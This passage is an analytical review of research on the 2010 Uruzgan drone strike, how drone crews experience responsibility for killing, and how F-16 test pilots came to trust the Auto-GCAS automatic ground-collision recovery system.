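Two hours later, while the vehicles were stopped for repairs, the pilot gave the controller a new count of 21 military-aged males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve without asking the screeners. The pilot radioed that they were "potential adolescents", and then "early teens". The screeners agreed to "adolescents" and soon reduced the number to one. Within about two minutes of the pilot's report, the controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

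Elish argues that speculation about a short figure on a screen became accepted fact as people repeated it over the radio. But the crew also added doubt about whether there were any children, while the doubt about their age disappeared. Both changes made a strike easier to justify, and neither was based on clearer video. The screeners agreed with the new description, which made it look confirmed, but they were watching the same video.

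Reports of weapons also became more certain. At 5:34 the screeners saw a "possible weapon" on one man. Two minutes later, according to the command post's log, the captain reported that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people, in two groups, carrying weapons.

The request for helicopters changed in a similar way. The captain had declared an "AirTIC", an unofficial term Special Forces used to bring aircraft close in case they were needed. The helicopter unit logged this as a "TIC" (troops in contact), which means soldiers are exchanging fire. The helicopter crews, who knew the team, took off believing it was about to be overrun.

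According to an account reposted in Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015), the helicopter crews heard about 21 military-aged males and three identified weapons before they fired, but nothing about adolescents or children. If this secondhand account is right, the crews didn't receive even the weakened version of the screeners' report.

The screeners' messages also went to Kandahar by text chat, without going through the pilot. An officer there heard about "one or two kids". The command post's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, reasoned that anyone recognizable as a child in such a poor picture must be fairly young, which was nearly the opposite of the conclusion reached on the radio. In Hutchins's terms, the system held two conflicting records of the same child, but nobody compared them before the strike.

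### The doubt that stayed in Nevada

Just before 7, two fighter jets flew over the area, against the captain's wishes, and the vehicles turned west. They were no longer approaching Khod, which should have weakened the case against them. But the controller suggested they might be "trying to flank us" (circling to attack from another side) or avoiding a fight. Both explanations assumed the passengers were Taliban.

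The lead screener in Florida was following the vehicles on a digital map and saw that they had passed every road they could have used to turn back. The screener wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and the crew's coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. The screener then wrote that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" ("blue" means friendly). The coordinator replied that the jets had spooked them.

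The pilot never passed this assessment to the controller, and the screener had no way to do so. The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a possible flanking force was the "most conservative call", because it kept the soldiers safe. To a former brigade commander on McHale's team, a conservative call meant not firing.

The pilot's view makes some sense for a crew whose job is to protect troops, since missing a real attack could have led to American and Afghan deaths. But the pilot could have passed on the screener's message without agreeing with it.

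By 8 o'clock the captain had other reasons to worry. In intercepted calls, fighters were told to gather. Soldiers on the edge of the village reported women and children leaving, and an intelligence report described a group from the north trying to join another for an attack. The captain concluded that the three vehicles were completing an encirclement and ordered the helicopters to attack. The pilots fired three missiles and stopped when they saw bright clothing and suspected that women were present. In the transcript that Alexander Holder studied, women were first reported within six minutes of the strike, and children within 25.

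The official count was 16 dead, all men, and 12 wounded, including a woman and three children. Elders from the victims' villages counted 23 dead, including boys of three and four. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives the death toll as "up to 23". The Army made 23 payments to the families of the dead, so it seems to have accepted the elders' figure in practice, regardless of what its investigators could confirm.

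### Four causes and six punishments

McHale's report named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the captain's decision to attack, and ill-defined terminology. It found that the crew had ignored or played down evidence that the convoy was harmless, and that the captain did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

The terminology was central to the decision. "Positive identification" officially meant reasonable certainty that something was a legitimate military target, but the crew and controller mostly used it for spotting weapons, which many Afghan civilians also carried. "Military-aged male" described a person's sex and apparent age, but McHale wrote that the term had come to imply hostility and recommended banning it.

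The rules allowed a strike against an "imminent" threat, which did not necessarily mean an immediate one. According to one of McHale's officers, the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometers from the troops when the gunship's crew first saw them and 15 kilometers away when the helicopters hit them. The captain believed the vehicles could reach the troops in 15 to 20 minutes. An officer in Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours. Because there was no agreed time limit, any of them could call the threat imminent.

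General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. McHale could not discipline the Predator crew, because this was an Army investigation and the crew belonged to the Air Force, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to conduct its own investigation. Elish notes that the lead screener was a contractor and so was not subject to military discipline. According to Alexander Holder, McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

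The inquiry's harshest words about the Air Force crew, such as "almost juvenile in their desire to engage the targets", came from an Army general, McHale, though Elish calls it an Air Force inquiry. In a statement that June, the US Air Force (2010) attributed the failure to both ground and air units, including the command posts. Both services had an interest in where the blame fell, but the transcript supports much of what McHale wrote about the crew.

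### How professionals came to see a convoy

McHale's account explains why the crew in Nevada did not pass on the screener's doubt. It explains less well why the controller already wanted to destroy the vehicles before the crew had examined them. A more disciplined crew would have passed on better information, but the people receiving it were already convinced that the vehicles should be destroyed.

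Elish thinks the report wrongly treats a general feature of this work as a lapse in procedure. The images were ambiguous, so people had to decide what they showed, and they relied on the categories and habits of their profession. Elish calls this "professional vision," a term from the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin. Goodwin studied how police expert witnesses at the trial of the officers who beat Rodney King taught jurors to see a man on the ground as a threat. In Uruzgan, terms such as "tactical movement" and "military-aged male" similarly drew people's attention to certain details and influenced how they interpreted them.

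This explains why sincere, trained people could agree on something false. Elish cites another case, from Iraq in 2003, in which two American pilots mistook British vehicles for Iraqi rocket launchers. Researchers who analyzed it found that the shared jargon that helped people coordinate quickly could also mislead them. But the need for interpretation doesn't explain why nearly every ambiguity in Uruzgan counted against the passengers.

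According to Elish, Gregory argues in *From a View to a Kill* (2011) that drone video belongs to a military "scopic regime", an organized way of seeing, and never offers a neutral view of the ground. If the crew saw the ground as the troops did, that would explain how they interpreted the dawn prayer, which would have looked ordinary to anyone who thought the passengers were travelers.

A military way of seeing can't fully explain the strike by itself, though, because the screeners and Cowan worked for the same military, watched the same video, and still doubted important parts of the story. They were also farther from the radio exchanges between the crew and the frightened team. Gregory's later essay allows for these differences by tracing how particular people built up the threat and others questioned it.

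Alexander Holder offers a more specific explanation. The crew's task was to find what the rules required for a strike: weapons, adult men and tactical movement. They worked hard at this and never seriously considered whether the passengers were civilians. Holder acknowledges that one case can't show how common this is. But his explanation fits the controller's remark about getting "enough to engage" very well, and a commander could act on it by assigning someone to look for evidence that the target is civilian.

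### Would a better machine have helped?

Elish uses the strike to criticize what she calls "techno-autonomy", the belief that advanced machines act capably independently of the people who build and run them. In a 2009 plan, the Air Force predicted that drones would use artificial intelligence to "detect" threats and targets. Such plans treat video as raw data from which a machine can extract facts. In Uruzgan, it took people in several places to produce even a simple statement about a child's age, and they got it wrong.

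Elish's criticism is convincing about drones in 2010, but it doesn't show that software would do worse. A program would have no wish to fire, and could keep the probability of "child" unchanged each time it relayed the report. Somebody would still have to decide what probability was high enough to act on, and what to infer from a group of men driving at night.

The helicopters in Uruzgan hit the vehicles their crews were aiming at. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Lucy Suchman, whose study of a copier influenced much of the cockpit fieldwork, argues that no improvement in a weapon's accuracy in hitting its designated target can settle whether that target is legitimate.

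Suchman also quotes the security scholar Lauren Wilcox, who doubts that sharper vision would prevent mistakes when viewers already feel that the people they see are dangerous. The strike partly supports this, since the Predator's better camera did not change the crew's mind. But the helicopter crews had heard that the Taliban were about to overrun their colleagues, and they still stopped firing when they saw the clothing, so a clear enough view can overcome even strong expectations.

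### What could have stopped the strike

The screener's message about distance might have been enough to prevent the strike, because it contradicted the captain's main reason for attacking. But the captain would have had to weigh it against the intercepted calls and the reports from the village. A stronger safeguard would have been a rule requiring the captain to confirm with Kandahar before attacking vehicles that far away.

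Such a rule might have made little difference for most of the night. The officer on duty in Kandahar, who had been in the job for three weeks, watched the video and acknowledged the captain's reports but did not wake any of the senior officers. The officer who took over at 7:35 was more experienced and fetched Cowan, who advised that nothing in the video showed hostile intent and recommended a show of force instead of a strike.

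At 8:20 a colonel telephoned from Bagram and pressed for an attack. The colonel believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod, and later admitted to not having looked at a map. Almost immediately after the call, another special operations unit offered helicopters to force the vehicles to stop so that soldiers could search them. The officers in Kandahar agreed, despite the colonel's call for an attack.

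The captain knew nothing about it. Kandahar would normally have reached the captain by sending a text message to the Predator crew in Nevada, whose pilot would have radioed the controller, who would have asked the captain to turn on a satellite phone. The captain claimed to have reported the coming attack to Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30, but the records available to investigators ended at 6:50. The day officer insisted that the command post would have stopped the attack if it had known.

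Stopping the vehicles would have involved some risk if the passengers had been fighters, but they were far enough from Khod that there was time to try. Stopping them would also have brought the helicopter crews close enough to see the women's clothing before anyone fired.

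## How drone crews see their responsibility and how others see it

The Predator crew in Nevada, the captain who ordered the Uruzgan strike and the helicopter crews who carried it out could each see the decisive act as someone else's. Even when a Reaper crew fires its own missile, the pilot releases it, the sensor operator guides it with a laser, and both depend on what troops, analysts and lawyers tell them. Sharing a killing this widely, and doing it through a machine, could leave people feeling little responsibility for it. Several researchers have asked drone crews about this, and the answers depend partly on who asked.

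### Making the donuts

Elish did her fieldwork in six places in the United States. The drone pilots and commanders she got to know were officers, so her account includes little from the enlisted sensor operators. One squadron commander, whom she calls Colonel Weston, had flown fighters in combat and now ran Reaper missions around the clock. Weston said patrolling a no-fly zone had left a fighter pilot with little to do, while the Reaper pilots were "saving lives on the ground every day". But people at the base also called the work "making the donuts", after an old television commercial in which a tired baker gets up every morning to do the same job.

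Officers defended the work in several ways. One major started an email list on drone pilots' "identity" and looked for their forerunners in the surveillance and tactical missions of the Vietnam War. Others described three generations of pilots: elite volunteers before 2007, then people transferred against their will, then those who chose the job and trained for it. This story was convenient because it attributed the bad behavior to people who had mostly moved on. It also had some basis, since the Air Force didn't give drone pilots their own career track until 2011, so ambitious officers had good reason to avoid the posting.

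The work looked more and more like a civilian job. Crews worked staggered shifts and rarely had time off together. National Guard members who flew drones on federal duty for less than thirty days did not qualify for housing and cost-of-living allowances, which made them cheap part-time labor. An administrator at another base, which had taken on Reapers partly to avoid closure, said that everyone used to hear the F-16s, but the Reaper work went on out of sight.

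Elish concludes that the officers' ideal of service conflicts with the conditions of their employment, and that they can't fully resolve this. That seems right about morale, but it explains less about status, since nurses and firefighters also work shifts and hardly anyone thinks less of them for it. Being out of reach of enemy fire hurt drone crews' status more than their working conditions did.

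### The "Nintendo medal"

In February 2013, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal, for people who had a direct effect on combat without facing its physical risks. It would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, which honors troops wounded or killed in action. Veterans' groups objected immediately. A picture of the medal as a gold game controller on a ribbon circulated on military blogs, and people began calling it the "Nintendo medal". Within months, Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, withdrew it. Drone crews instead became eligible for a small attachment to existing medals, and the Pentagon later created one marked "R", for "remote".

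The veterans had a fair point about rank, but the dispute was also about whether drone crews deserved this kind of honor at all. In 2010, Colonel Eric Mathewson, who commanded the drone wing at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, had unsuccessfully nominated some of its members for the Distinguished Flying Cross. He argued that valor means doing what is right, not risking your life. Few soldiers would accept that definition, since it leaves no word for what they admire in someone who advances under fire. Still, he had found a real gap, because the Air Force had no suitable way to honor a crew that saved a platoon.

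Elish finds a precedent for drone crews in Mindell's history of the USS *Monitor*, an armored warship of the American Civil War. One of its officers wrote home that "there is not danger enough to give us glory", although the *Monitor*'s crew, unlike drone crews, were aboard the vessel they operated.

Two former test pilots told Elish that medals no longer meant anything, then acknowledged that medals help officers get promoted. Recognition as combat troops also affects health care. Hot Air's *The casualties at the other end of the drone kill* (2022), which reposts part of a press investigation, reports that the military did not count drone crews as combat troops, so they seldom got the same recovery periods or mental-health screening as other fighters. One captain had flown hundreds of missions, but the captain's file listed "none" under "combat service".

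### Forty-three diaries

Weston had years of practice talking to the press, and Elish found that their first few conversations followed a familiar script. In *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, the management scholars Rauch and Ansari avoided this problem by reading the private diaries of 43 current and former members of the Air Force's drone program, including pilots, operators, technicians and support staff. The diarists had written for themselves, some for as long as 12 years. Rauch and Ansari interviewed all 43, and one of the researchers also spent 125 hours observing daily work on a US base.

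Rauch and Ansari find that drones changed the work in three ways. First, they created a closeness at a distance that the paper calls "distanciated intimacy". One pilot wrote of watching a family for so long that he had "attended" a son's wedding and, after one of the crew's strikes, the burial of several cousins. Second, drones removed the separation between war and home. One operator described leaving a mission over Pakistan and being expected, almost at once, to enjoy a daughter's birthday party, though others were glad to be home for school recitals. Third, the legal and moral terms of the work changed. Fighter pilots had usually taken off with approval to strike, but drone crews had to judge the age and sex of people on a screen and might consult lawyers until the last moment.

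Many of the diarists felt both proud and ashamed of their job. When one came back from Iraq, he received a medal, a bonus and a free haircut. He wrote that after a year in the drone program, nobody cared about his service, although he had killed more people while working in the United States than during his whole tour in Iraq.

According to the study's table, 21 crew members coped by relying on a soldier's duty to serve and follow orders, 15 by finding a new purpose in the work, such as protecting local people, and seven by treating it as a job that paid well. (The text gives 20, 17 and 7, which adds up to one person too many.) Fourteen eventually left, including six of the seven people who were new to the military but only eight of the 36 with earlier service. The veterans weren't necessarily less troubled, since they also had more to give up by leaving.

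Rauch and Ansari write that they saw no denials of responsibility. But one pilot they quote says, "It is the responsibility of others to make decisions who we target", and describes himself as merely carrying out those decisions. He may be right about who chose the targets, but his statement still sounds very close to a denial of responsibility.

The diaries are unusually candid, but the diarists recruited one another, and people who keep a diary and let a stranger read it may dwell more than their colleagues on what they have done. The effect of working remotely is also hard to separate from the effect of killing, though studies of other drone crews could help. *‘Drones for good’*, an ethnography of the Dutch national police drone team, reports that drones changed officers' moral values at work as well as their tasks.

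### Crews who had killed

Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown the F-16, the Predator and the Reaper, interviewed only people who had fired a drone's weapon or guided the weapon to its target. His thesis, written for the Air Force's Air University, analyzes the answers of 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators, all of whom had killed, from 13 squadrons. Campo calls the study ethnographic, but it consists of one interview per person, averaging about 50 minutes.

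Seventy-four percent of the 111 remembered a significant emotional reaction to their first kill. The reaction included positive feelings for 57 percent, usually about having done the job well or protected troops, and negative feelings such as sadness or distress for 32 percent. Some had both. One was "elated for a job well done" and sad the next day, but never doubted that the people had to die.

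In seven cases the bad feelings disrupted the person's work or home life. All seven had joined the drone program as their first Air Force job, and none had been on a combat deployment. Crew members whose squadrons didn't usually socialize after a mission were more than three times as likely to report a negative emotional reaction to their first strike. This suggests that the loss of shared time off at Weston's base mattered, but it doesn't prove that socializing helps, because squadrons differ in other ways.

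Reactions also depended on what happened during the strike:

| Type of strike | Crew members who reported negative emotions |
|---|---|
| First strike, without the complications below | 28% |
| Strike to support friendly troops in danger | 53% |
| Strike that caused, or nearly caused, collateral damage | 67% |
| Strike that caused, or nearly caused, unintended casualties | 73% |

Campo withholds the number of cases for security reasons, and the samples were small. Even so, people who saw only shapes on a screen would have had little reason to react so differently.

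None of Campo's interviewees reported a personal connection with someone they had tracked and then killed, even after following that person for a long time. This seems to contradict the diaries, perhaps partly because Campo asked about targets, whereas some diarists had grown fond of bystanders and given them nicknames. It probably also matters that a lieutenant colonel was asking the question, in a squadron briefing room or office. Some of the same interviewees said they had watched funerals and that the children on the screen looked like their own.

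### Whether distance makes killing easy

Campo found that four of the 111 had avoided a strike because they were uncomfortable with killing, and two of them had hidden the reason from their commanders. In *On Killing*, the military writer Dave Grossman claimed never to have found anyone who refused to kill from the greatest distances. His claim fits bomber crews and gunners better, since they seldom saw the people they hit. Reaper crews are even farther away but usually see the result.

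Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who became an academic, had also assumed that drone crews must be morally detached. In *The Psychologist*, Lee describes interviewing 45 serving members of British Reaper crews, 21 former members, and 24 spouses and partners, and finding the crews acutely aware of what their actions meant. In *Inside Britain's Reaper Force*, a review of Lee's book about the crews, US Air Force pilot Chapa (2018) retells how Lee watched a strike from inside a ground control station and smelled burnt flesh and disinfectant. The smell came from Lee's memory of caring for wounded troops during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many younger crew members have no such memories, but one British pilot without earlier operational experience said that his heart had never gone so fast as on his first shot.

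In 2010 Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, warned that crews who fight through screens might develop a "Playstation" mentality toward killing. All of Campo's interviewees denied that flying a drone was like playing a video game, and several found the comparison insulting. Their denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because drone crews know which answer is acceptable, much as airline pilots know that they should always check the mode display.

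A more careful version of the argument is that crews might find it easier to fire when they are in no danger and are watching people who can't look back, whatever they feel afterward. This doesn't require them to mistake war for a game. The Predator crew's eager talk over Uruzgan is consistent with this argument, as is a remark by one of Campo's interviewees: "I want to be disconnected. It helps me prevent the remorse." Fourteen people, about one in six of those who answered the question, said that they sometimes or often felt disconnected from combat. Thirteen of them had also reported a psychological reaction to their first kill, but feeling bad afterward doesn't rule out having found it easier to fire.

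Testing that claim would require comparing drone crews with other crews who faced similar targets, and none of these studies does so. Safety could also make a crew slower to fire, because the crew can wait without putting itself in danger. According to Chapa, a British Reaper crew once had clearance to strike an armed man near friendly troops but thought small details were wrong. The controller on the ground told them, "Brothers are going to die because of you." The pilot decided the man was a farmer and held fire.

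Mental-health surveys don't settle the matter either. Campo summarizes a 2014 Air Force survey of 1,084 drone operators, in which 4.3 percent reported moderate to extreme symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). That is at the low end of the 4 to 18 percent range the survey gives for troops returning from the battlefield. In another survey, 26 percent of active-duty crew members were emotionally exhausted, compared with 14 percent in the Guard and reserves, and they mostly attributed their stress to things like shift work, not combat. Campo notes that these surveys mixed people who had killed with people who hadn't, and that some included intelligence staff. Elish adds that the Air Force sponsored all the research available to her, and that stigma and fear for their careers may discourage people from admitting symptoms.

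PTSD may also be the wrong measure of harm to drone crews. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) argues that standard PTSD treatments, which deal with fear, don't fully suit people who were never in physical danger. Drone crews may instead suffer moral injury, lasting distress at having done or witnessed something they believe was wrong. *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* suggests that operators may be exposed to moral injury because they are morally engaged. A crew member could therefore have no symptoms of PTSD and still feel deeply guilty.

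### Who agrees to talk

Campo interviewed volunteers who were still serving and whose commanders had agreed to the visit. People badly damaged by killing might already have left. A psychologist at Creech told Campo that, by his or her estimate, the Air Force's main combat command had taken fewer than ten people off drone flying duties in four years because of combat-related trauma. But this estimate leaves out people who quit or kept quiet. Serving crew members also have reason to conceal enjoyment and doubt. Only one of the 111 told Campo that he wished he could shoot more.

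The former crew members who speak out in public are not typical either. Elish notes that those who had condemned their Air Force drone work were all enlisted sensor operators, not pilots. Jevglevskaja and Galliott, who analyzed memoirs, interviews and documentaries for *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, warn in their subtitle of "the danger of generalization". Chapa points out that Lee asked crews for their most memorable experiences, so a reader of the interviews might wrongly conclude that every mission poses a moral dilemma.

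Campo's interviewees often reconciled themselves to killing by saying that the dead were "bad" people who were trying to kill Americans. This may have been true in many cases, but even an honest crew can't confirm it for an interviewer, because crews learn who their targets are largely from the same organization that asks them to fire. After Uruzgan, it took an investigation and the testimony of village elders to establish who had been in the vehicles.

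### Feeling responsible, getting credit, answering for it

Elish uses "responsibility" to cover praise and pride as well as blame and guilt. A crew member can have any of these without the others. The diarist with the free haircut felt responsible for more deaths after his year with drones than after Iraq, but got less credit. The military honors people mostly for the danger they face, which has little to do with how much they contributed to a death.

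Some critics, such as Grégoire Chamayou, don't want crews to get more credit. He objects that stories of traumatized drone operators make a one-sided form of killing seem heroic. This is a reasonable warning about how officials might use such stories. But a crew's distress doesn't show that a strike was justified, and people can acknowledge the distress without approving of the strike.

Whether someone should answer for a strike depends largely on what they could have done about it. Chapa explains that when a Reaper supports troops, the controller on the ground gives clearance to fire, but clearance is not an order, and the pilot must also consent. A pilot who fires therefore shares the decision with the ground commander, although refusing can be very hard when troops are under fire.

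The sensor operator's position is more awkward than the pilot's. Within the crew, the pilot has the final say on whether to fire, but once the missile is in the air, the sensor operator does almost all the guiding. In Campo's interviews, sensor operators were significantly more likely than pilots to have negative thoughts about their work after a first kill, such as wanting to transfer to another job. They also reported disruptive emotions about three times as often, though so few people reported them that the difference could be due to chance. Differences in training might explain these results, but it may also be especially hard to hold a laser on someone whom another person has decided to kill.

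After the Uruzgan strike, whether people could be disciplined depended more on their rank and employer than on how much they had influenced it. Their feelings about their role did not reliably reflect what they had done either, since the Predator's pilot still told investigators that the crew had been cautious.

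## Fighter pilots and a system that takes the controls

A Reaper crew that has doubts about a target can hold fire, because the missile stays on the aircraft until a person releases it. On many of the Air Force's F-16 fighters, by contrast, if the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot does nothing, Auto-GCAS takes over the controls and flies it clear. The Air Force put the system into service in 2014, after about 30 years of development. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the Air Force cleared for release, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots during that development. Shortly before the system entered service, a team of researchers studied the test pilots and engineers who had worked on it.

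### How the recovery works

Auto-GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which the Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or stared too long at a target. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, ground collisions account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths and about half of F-16 losses. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) gives the same share for deaths but puts the share of aircraft losses at 26 percent, perhaps because that figure includes other types of aircraft.

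Niedober, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that the computer compares the jet's projected path with its terrain map and predicts how the jet would move in a hard recovery. If waiting any longer would use up the last 1.5 seconds in which that recovery could still clear the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at 5 g, pressing the pilot into the seat with five times the normal force of gravity.

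The 1.5 seconds are therefore the time left to start the recovery, and impact would come later. By a rough calculation, a jet diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots loses about 600 feet while pulling out at 5 g, and nearly another 600 feet in the 1.5 seconds before that. At 500 feet, a jet in that dive is already too low to recover, while a pilot flying level over a plain at the same height needs no help. This is why the designers set the threshold in seconds, whereas earlier systems used height above the ground.

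The head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot, can give some warning. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at its left and right and move toward each other as the danger grows, meeting when the recovery starts. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog, and can switch it off in flight. An override is useful only if a pilot can manage it under pressure, and the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners could not.

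### Why preventing a crash came third

The designers required, in order of importance, that the system do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, not impede the mission, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks last, though it is the system's purpose, because the system can only prevent them if pilots leave it on. Fighter pilots would turn off a system that pulled up every jet below 10,000 feet, even though it would prevent nearly all collisions.

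The F-16's history supported this ranking. Amy Burns, who managed the program at AFRL, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had already received six different warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flight hour. The warnings could not help a pilot who was unconscious. They also tended to come too early, so other pilots ignored them or turned them off. Parasuraman and Riley's term for this is disuse, caused here by nuisance activations.

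The designers therefore had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots not to resent it. The Air Force's test team had run out of American money and found a partner in Sweden, and in 1997 it flew a series of tests to measure this. Pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions, pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated how anxious they had been. The ratings helped the team correct for mistimed recoveries, because a pilot had probably pulled up later than intended if he or she reported unusual anxiety, and early if he or she reported very little.

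The team concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and timely. The recovery had to use much of the jet's ability to maneuver, as pilots do when they pull up late, and it could not start more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget, because all the system's errors had to fit inside it. If the map, position and predicted maneuver were together uncertain by three seconds, the computer would have to either start too early and annoy the pilot or risk hitting the ground. The first version, in 1984, used a radar altimeter to measure height above the ground. The team had begun using digital terrain maps by the early 1990s.

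The engineers also based their main argument for taking control away from the pilot on this figure. Earlier work had shown that an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react to a warning and consistently begin a proper recovery. A warning two seconds ahead comes earlier than the 1.5-second limit allows, and a later one leaves the pilot too little time. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning and that the recovery has to be automatic.

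The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on pilots objecting to an early warning as much as to a system that moves the stick early. The test flights measured when pilots thought it was time to pull up, not when they would tolerate a symbol on the display. The chevrons appear before the 1.5-second mark, and some test pilots liked them because they left time to recover by hand. The better argument for automatic recovery is that no warning can help a pilot who has blacked out.

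It is also doubtful that the same 1.5 seconds would suit every kind of flying. Niedober and colleagues write that the limit is the same for all aircraft because the predicted maneuver already accounts for differences in performance. But pilots' tolerance also depends on what happens if the recovery fails. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, a pilot with military, commercial and private experience said that in a light airplane recovery has to come early because "I don't have two yellow handles to pull", referring to the handles that fire an ejection seat.

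### Eighteen months among test pilots

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives the fullest account of what pilots thought of Auto-GCAS before it entered service. Their 18-month project used the sociologist Michael Burawoy's approach, which combines close observation with wider theory. They studied 15 experimental test pilots, 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65. All had flown with the system at least once, and half had at least two and a half years of experience with it.

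The researchers had planned two-hour interviews, but the pilots were too busy, so the researchers switched to an online questionnaire followed by an interview of about an hour, which could be as short as 20 minutes. They made up for some of the lost interview time by watching test missions from the first briefing to the last, attending test pilots' conferences, and joining the pilots at meals and after work. They also visited four air bases. Officials who knew the test pilots arranged the introductions.

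The pilots worried most that Auto-GCAS would interfere. They said it did not act sooner than they would have themselves, so they trusted it not to spoil a mission. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, identify the absence of false alarms as the most important reason these pilots trusted it. It also helped that they recognized the recovery from their own training and had repeatedly seen the system work in tests.

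The researchers asked the pilots to choose, on a ten-level scale, the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS. Sixty-four percent would accept level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the human. The pilots had already flown and helped to develop a system that fits this description, which may explain why so many accepted it. Those with the least exposure to the system chose the lowest levels. The others may have grown more comfortable with automation through experience, or those who liked the project may have stayed with it longer.

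Eleven pilots also drew their trust on a graph. One axis showed how capable they thought the system was, the other how much they trusted it, and a diagonal line marked trust that matched capability. The pilots started well below the line and ended just under it. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as trust becoming well calibrated, with some healthy skepticism remaining. The graph is a good record of how the pilots thought their views had changed, but it can't show that they relied on the system appropriately, because each pilot supplied both ratings. A pilot who greatly overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would also have landed on the line.

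### Trusting the people who built it

Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the program's engineers and managers, thought them competent, and could talk to them honestly. They said this had led them to trust Auto-GCAS before they flew with it. They were also more likely to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did.

The companion study by Niedober and colleagues covered 15 engineers, 12 of whom gave interviews. Most had spent between one and 20 years as engineers on the system's flight tests. They felt responsible for the lives of the test pilots, who had to fly the system to its limits, and tried to make up for their lack of cockpit experience by being meticulous with data. Their trust had also risen to a little short of the diagonal. Eighty percent would accept level seven.

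The researchers also asked the engineers to guess which level the pilots would choose. The most common guess, made by 46 percent, was level seven. Niedober and colleagues present this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots well, but more than half of the engineers were wrong about what most pilots wanted. The threshold flights are more convincing evidence of understanding, because there the engineers measured what pilots did instead of guessing.

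A pilot who has no experience with a system can reasonably trust colleagues instead, if the colleagues are good and the pilot is in a position to know that. Test pilots talk to the engineers, see the data and can ask for changes. Most squadron pilots never meet the engineers and know the system by its reputation, which can be wrong. The researchers heard gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although the aircraft that had crashed did not carry it. They suspected that opponents of the program had spread some of the rumors. They also met pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had flown with something else. The Air Force had several systems with similar names.

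### "Weeds out the weak"

Some of the opposition had little to do with how well the system worked. Koltai and colleagues heard of a belief in the Air Force that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". On this view, good pilots don't crash, so they don't need a device that prevents crashes. But even a skilled pilot can black out, and nearly every test pilot in the study mentioned a colleague who had died flying into the ground.

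Pilots can accept that good pilots crash and still not feel at risk themselves. One interviewee pointed out that nobody takes off expecting to crash. Koltai and colleagues found that pilots described Auto-GCAS as good for the fighter community and said little about needing it themselves. In the earlier version of the paper, a number of pilots said they would not need the system because they were competent. In the later version, those pilots merely failed to mention how it would improve their own safety. The later claim is much weaker, since pilots asked about a system's benefits might talk about the whole force without meaning to exclude themselves.

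The belief also affected funding. Interviewees said that combat equipment usually gets funded ahead of safety equipment, and for years Auto-GCAS continued only as a side project on a test aircraft. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. An official study in 2005 and 2006 then found that warning systems had not changed the rate of ground collisions, and that the Air Force could reach the target in fighters only with Auto-GCAS. The program's supporters presented the system to commanders and pilots as a way to improve combat performance as well as safety.

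The interviewees often attributed resistance to age. They contrasted an older "fly-by-the-seat-of-your-pants" generation with a younger "Nintendo" one that had grown up with automation, and thought that older pilots, including some in senior posts, would be the slowest to accept the system. At conferences, the researchers heard older pilots insist that automation can't replace the pilot, but the rest of the evidence is mostly what pilots said about one another. Older pilots had also lived through more of the F-16's failed warning systems, so they may have been drawing a sensible conclusion from experience. A study of 15 people can't separate the effects of age from those of experience.

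The paper's claims about foreign pilots are weaker still. The researchers wanted to include pilots from other countries but could not recruit any, and all 15 participants were white and born in the United States. A few of them said that pilots from "non-Western or Soviet nations", who take orders from controllers on the ground, might be more likely to comply with Auto-GCAS because their cultures prefer conformity. Participants also suggested that East Asian pilots might rely on it heavily because they respect hierarchy. Koltai and colleagues call this an interesting hypothesis, but it is secondhand opinion about whole nations and doesn't fit the way Auto-GCAS works very well. The system gives no orders to obey, so a pilot can only leave it alone, override it or switch it off. Most of the American test pilots were content to leave it alone, and nobody attributed that to a cultural preference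 for conformity.

### Flying lower

The designers did not want Auto-GCAS to change how anyone flew. Three of the 15 test pilots thought it would, and one admitted feeling more comfortable flying lower because of it. Koltai and colleagues treat this as misuse. A pilot who believes the system will always rescue them might fly more aggressively and use it as a weapon of sorts.

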